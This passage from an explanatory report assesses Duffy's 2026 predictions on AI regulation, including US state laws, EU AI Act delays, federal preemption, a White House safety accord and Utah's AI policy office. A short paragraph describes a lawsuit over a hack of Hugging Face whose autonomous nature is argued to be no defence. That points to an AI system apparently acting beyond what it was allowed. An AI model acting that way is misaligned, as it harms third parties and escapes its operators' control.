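Duffy has no known public position on state AI laws or federal preemption. Her May 2025 essay with Elbaum on research funding mentions the moratorium but doesn't take a position on it, and her later writing on state government doesn't endorse or oppose preemption.

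### Duffy's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Duffy predicted what state laws would do if they stayed in place. Her short essay "Governing AI Systems in 2026: Two Tracks, No Map" appeared in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. The two tracks were the messy work of putting new rules into practice and a more theoretical argument about what autonomous AI means for law, rights and power.

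On the practical side, Duffy expected AI to "collide with serious enforcement for the first time" and a patchwork of US state rules to "start to bite." She named four American and European rules with dates in 2026, which had different outcomes.

Illinois's law took effect on January 1, roughly as Duffy expected. It requires employers to notify people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and it bars uses of AI that lead to discrimination.

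Duffy expected Colorado's "comprehensive AI Act" to take effect in June, but Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, so the original never did. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

California's AI Transparency Act was set to take effect on August 2, after legislators pushed it back from January. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to let users add a visible label. The Great American AI Act would have preempted part of this law, but Congress did not act before August.

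Duffy's largest error was her prediction that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, would take full effect in August. The EU amended the Act in July, a few days before that deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the requirements now begin on December 2, 2027, except for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, where they begin on August 2, 2028. Duffy also gave the wrong maximum penalty for breaching these requirements. The figure she cited, €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, applies to banned uses of AI, while the maximum for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent.

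Two of her four dates therefore failed, and they belonged to the two most ambitious laws. This supports her view that "implementing it is devilishly difficult," although she pictured companies and regulators struggling with rules already in force, whereas legislators in Colorado and Brussels changed the rules before enforcement could begin. Political pressure from industry, and in Colorado's case from Washington, was probably as important as any practical difficulty. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), so the patchwork kept growing.

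Duffy's second track raised the question "Who bears responsibility for an AI system's actions?", which she left open. She asked whether the law should treat AI agents as actors with duties or even as persons with rights, and thought 2026 might be a "banner year" for lawsuits and legislation on the issue. Her concern was partly geopolitical, because countries with permissive rules could attract investment in AI agents, much as offshore financial centers attract capital.

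So far the practical dispute has been over the older question of when a company must pay for what its product does, rather than whether an AI system is a legal person. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs sued in a California court under a state computer crime law and argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defense. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." State law often determines when companies are liable, and California had already barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

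### Where most people will meet AI

Duffy gave more weight to the states' role in October 2026, when she answered students' questions for the Council on Foreign Relations. She pointed out that American states run much of what national governments run elsewhere, including schools, elections, health care and policing. She argued that most people will therefore encounter AI through state and local decisions, such as which applications run on a classroom laptop, how insurers use AI to decide about care, and whether the local police use facial recognition. She encouraged young people who wanted to influence how society uses AI to start at the state and local level.

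The argument is strongest for schools and police, where local officials choose the systems and sign the contracts. It is weaker for health insurance, because the federal government runs Medicare and federal law keeps states from regulating the many employer health plans that pay claims with the company's own money. A state rule on AI and insurance claims can therefore fail to cover a large share of the state's workers.

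In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside its commerce department. A company that wants to try an AI product but fears breaking an existing rule can apply to the office for a temporary agreement, which might limit fines or give the company time to fix a violation. In exchange, the company accepts safeguards and shares what it learns. The office uses the results to advise legislators on permanent rules.

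In an early test, the office reached an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and studied such tools more widely. In 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricting what their operators can do with users' health data. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system can renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs.

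The 2024 law that created the office also partly answered Duffy's question about responsibility. A business that breaks Utah's consumer protection law can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or took the action.

Utah is a favorable example because it hired people to understand the technology. A small school district buying a tutoring app may have nobody who can evaluate it. Still, Utah's office shows why regulating AI and encouraging its use aren't always opposing aims. Duffy had made this point in general terms in 2024.

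The effect of preemption on Utah would depend on the bill. The House version of the moratorium exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, so Utah's temporary agreements would probably have survived, but its chatbot law would have been at risk. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both leave room for state rules on how people use AI, so most of the decisions Duffy described would stay with the states even if Congress passed the leading bill. Trump's December order offers less protection. It directs advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, but that limit applies only to the legislative proposal, not to the task force or the funding conditions.

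### Had Washington taken on AI governance?

In the same October answer, Duffy wrote of AI governance that "as of this moment, at least, the federal government hasn't taken that on." By then the Trump administration had taken two actions that complicate her statement.

The first was the June 2, 2026, order on AI and cybersecurity. It was meant to give defenders a head start after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved able to find and exploit hidden flaws in real software. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs a classified process to decide which models are "covered frontier models," which developers can voluntarily submit for the early 30-day review. The Treasury Department leads a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

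According to Ferren and Nguyen, Trump had nearly signed a version with a 90-day review in May but withdrew it over fears that it would hurt American companies competing with China. Ferren expected the leading American developers to take part anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules later. He doubted the head start would last, because other models may soon have similar abilities and many organizations are slow to install fixes.

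The second move came on September 29, two days before Duffy's answers appeared, when Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Some of them were already doing part of what they promised. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. According to the text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time."

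Duffy's statement is too broad if governance includes voluntary agreements. The June order gave federal agencies a role in examining new models, and an outside audit could expose problems that a company would prefer to ignore. Congress had also passed one narrow but binding law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

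But Duffy was right about governing an industry in the sense most people mean. A developer could skip the federal review or break its promises under the accord, and no court would enforce either document against it. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois had gone further, passing frontier safety laws that the June draft in Congress would have replaced.
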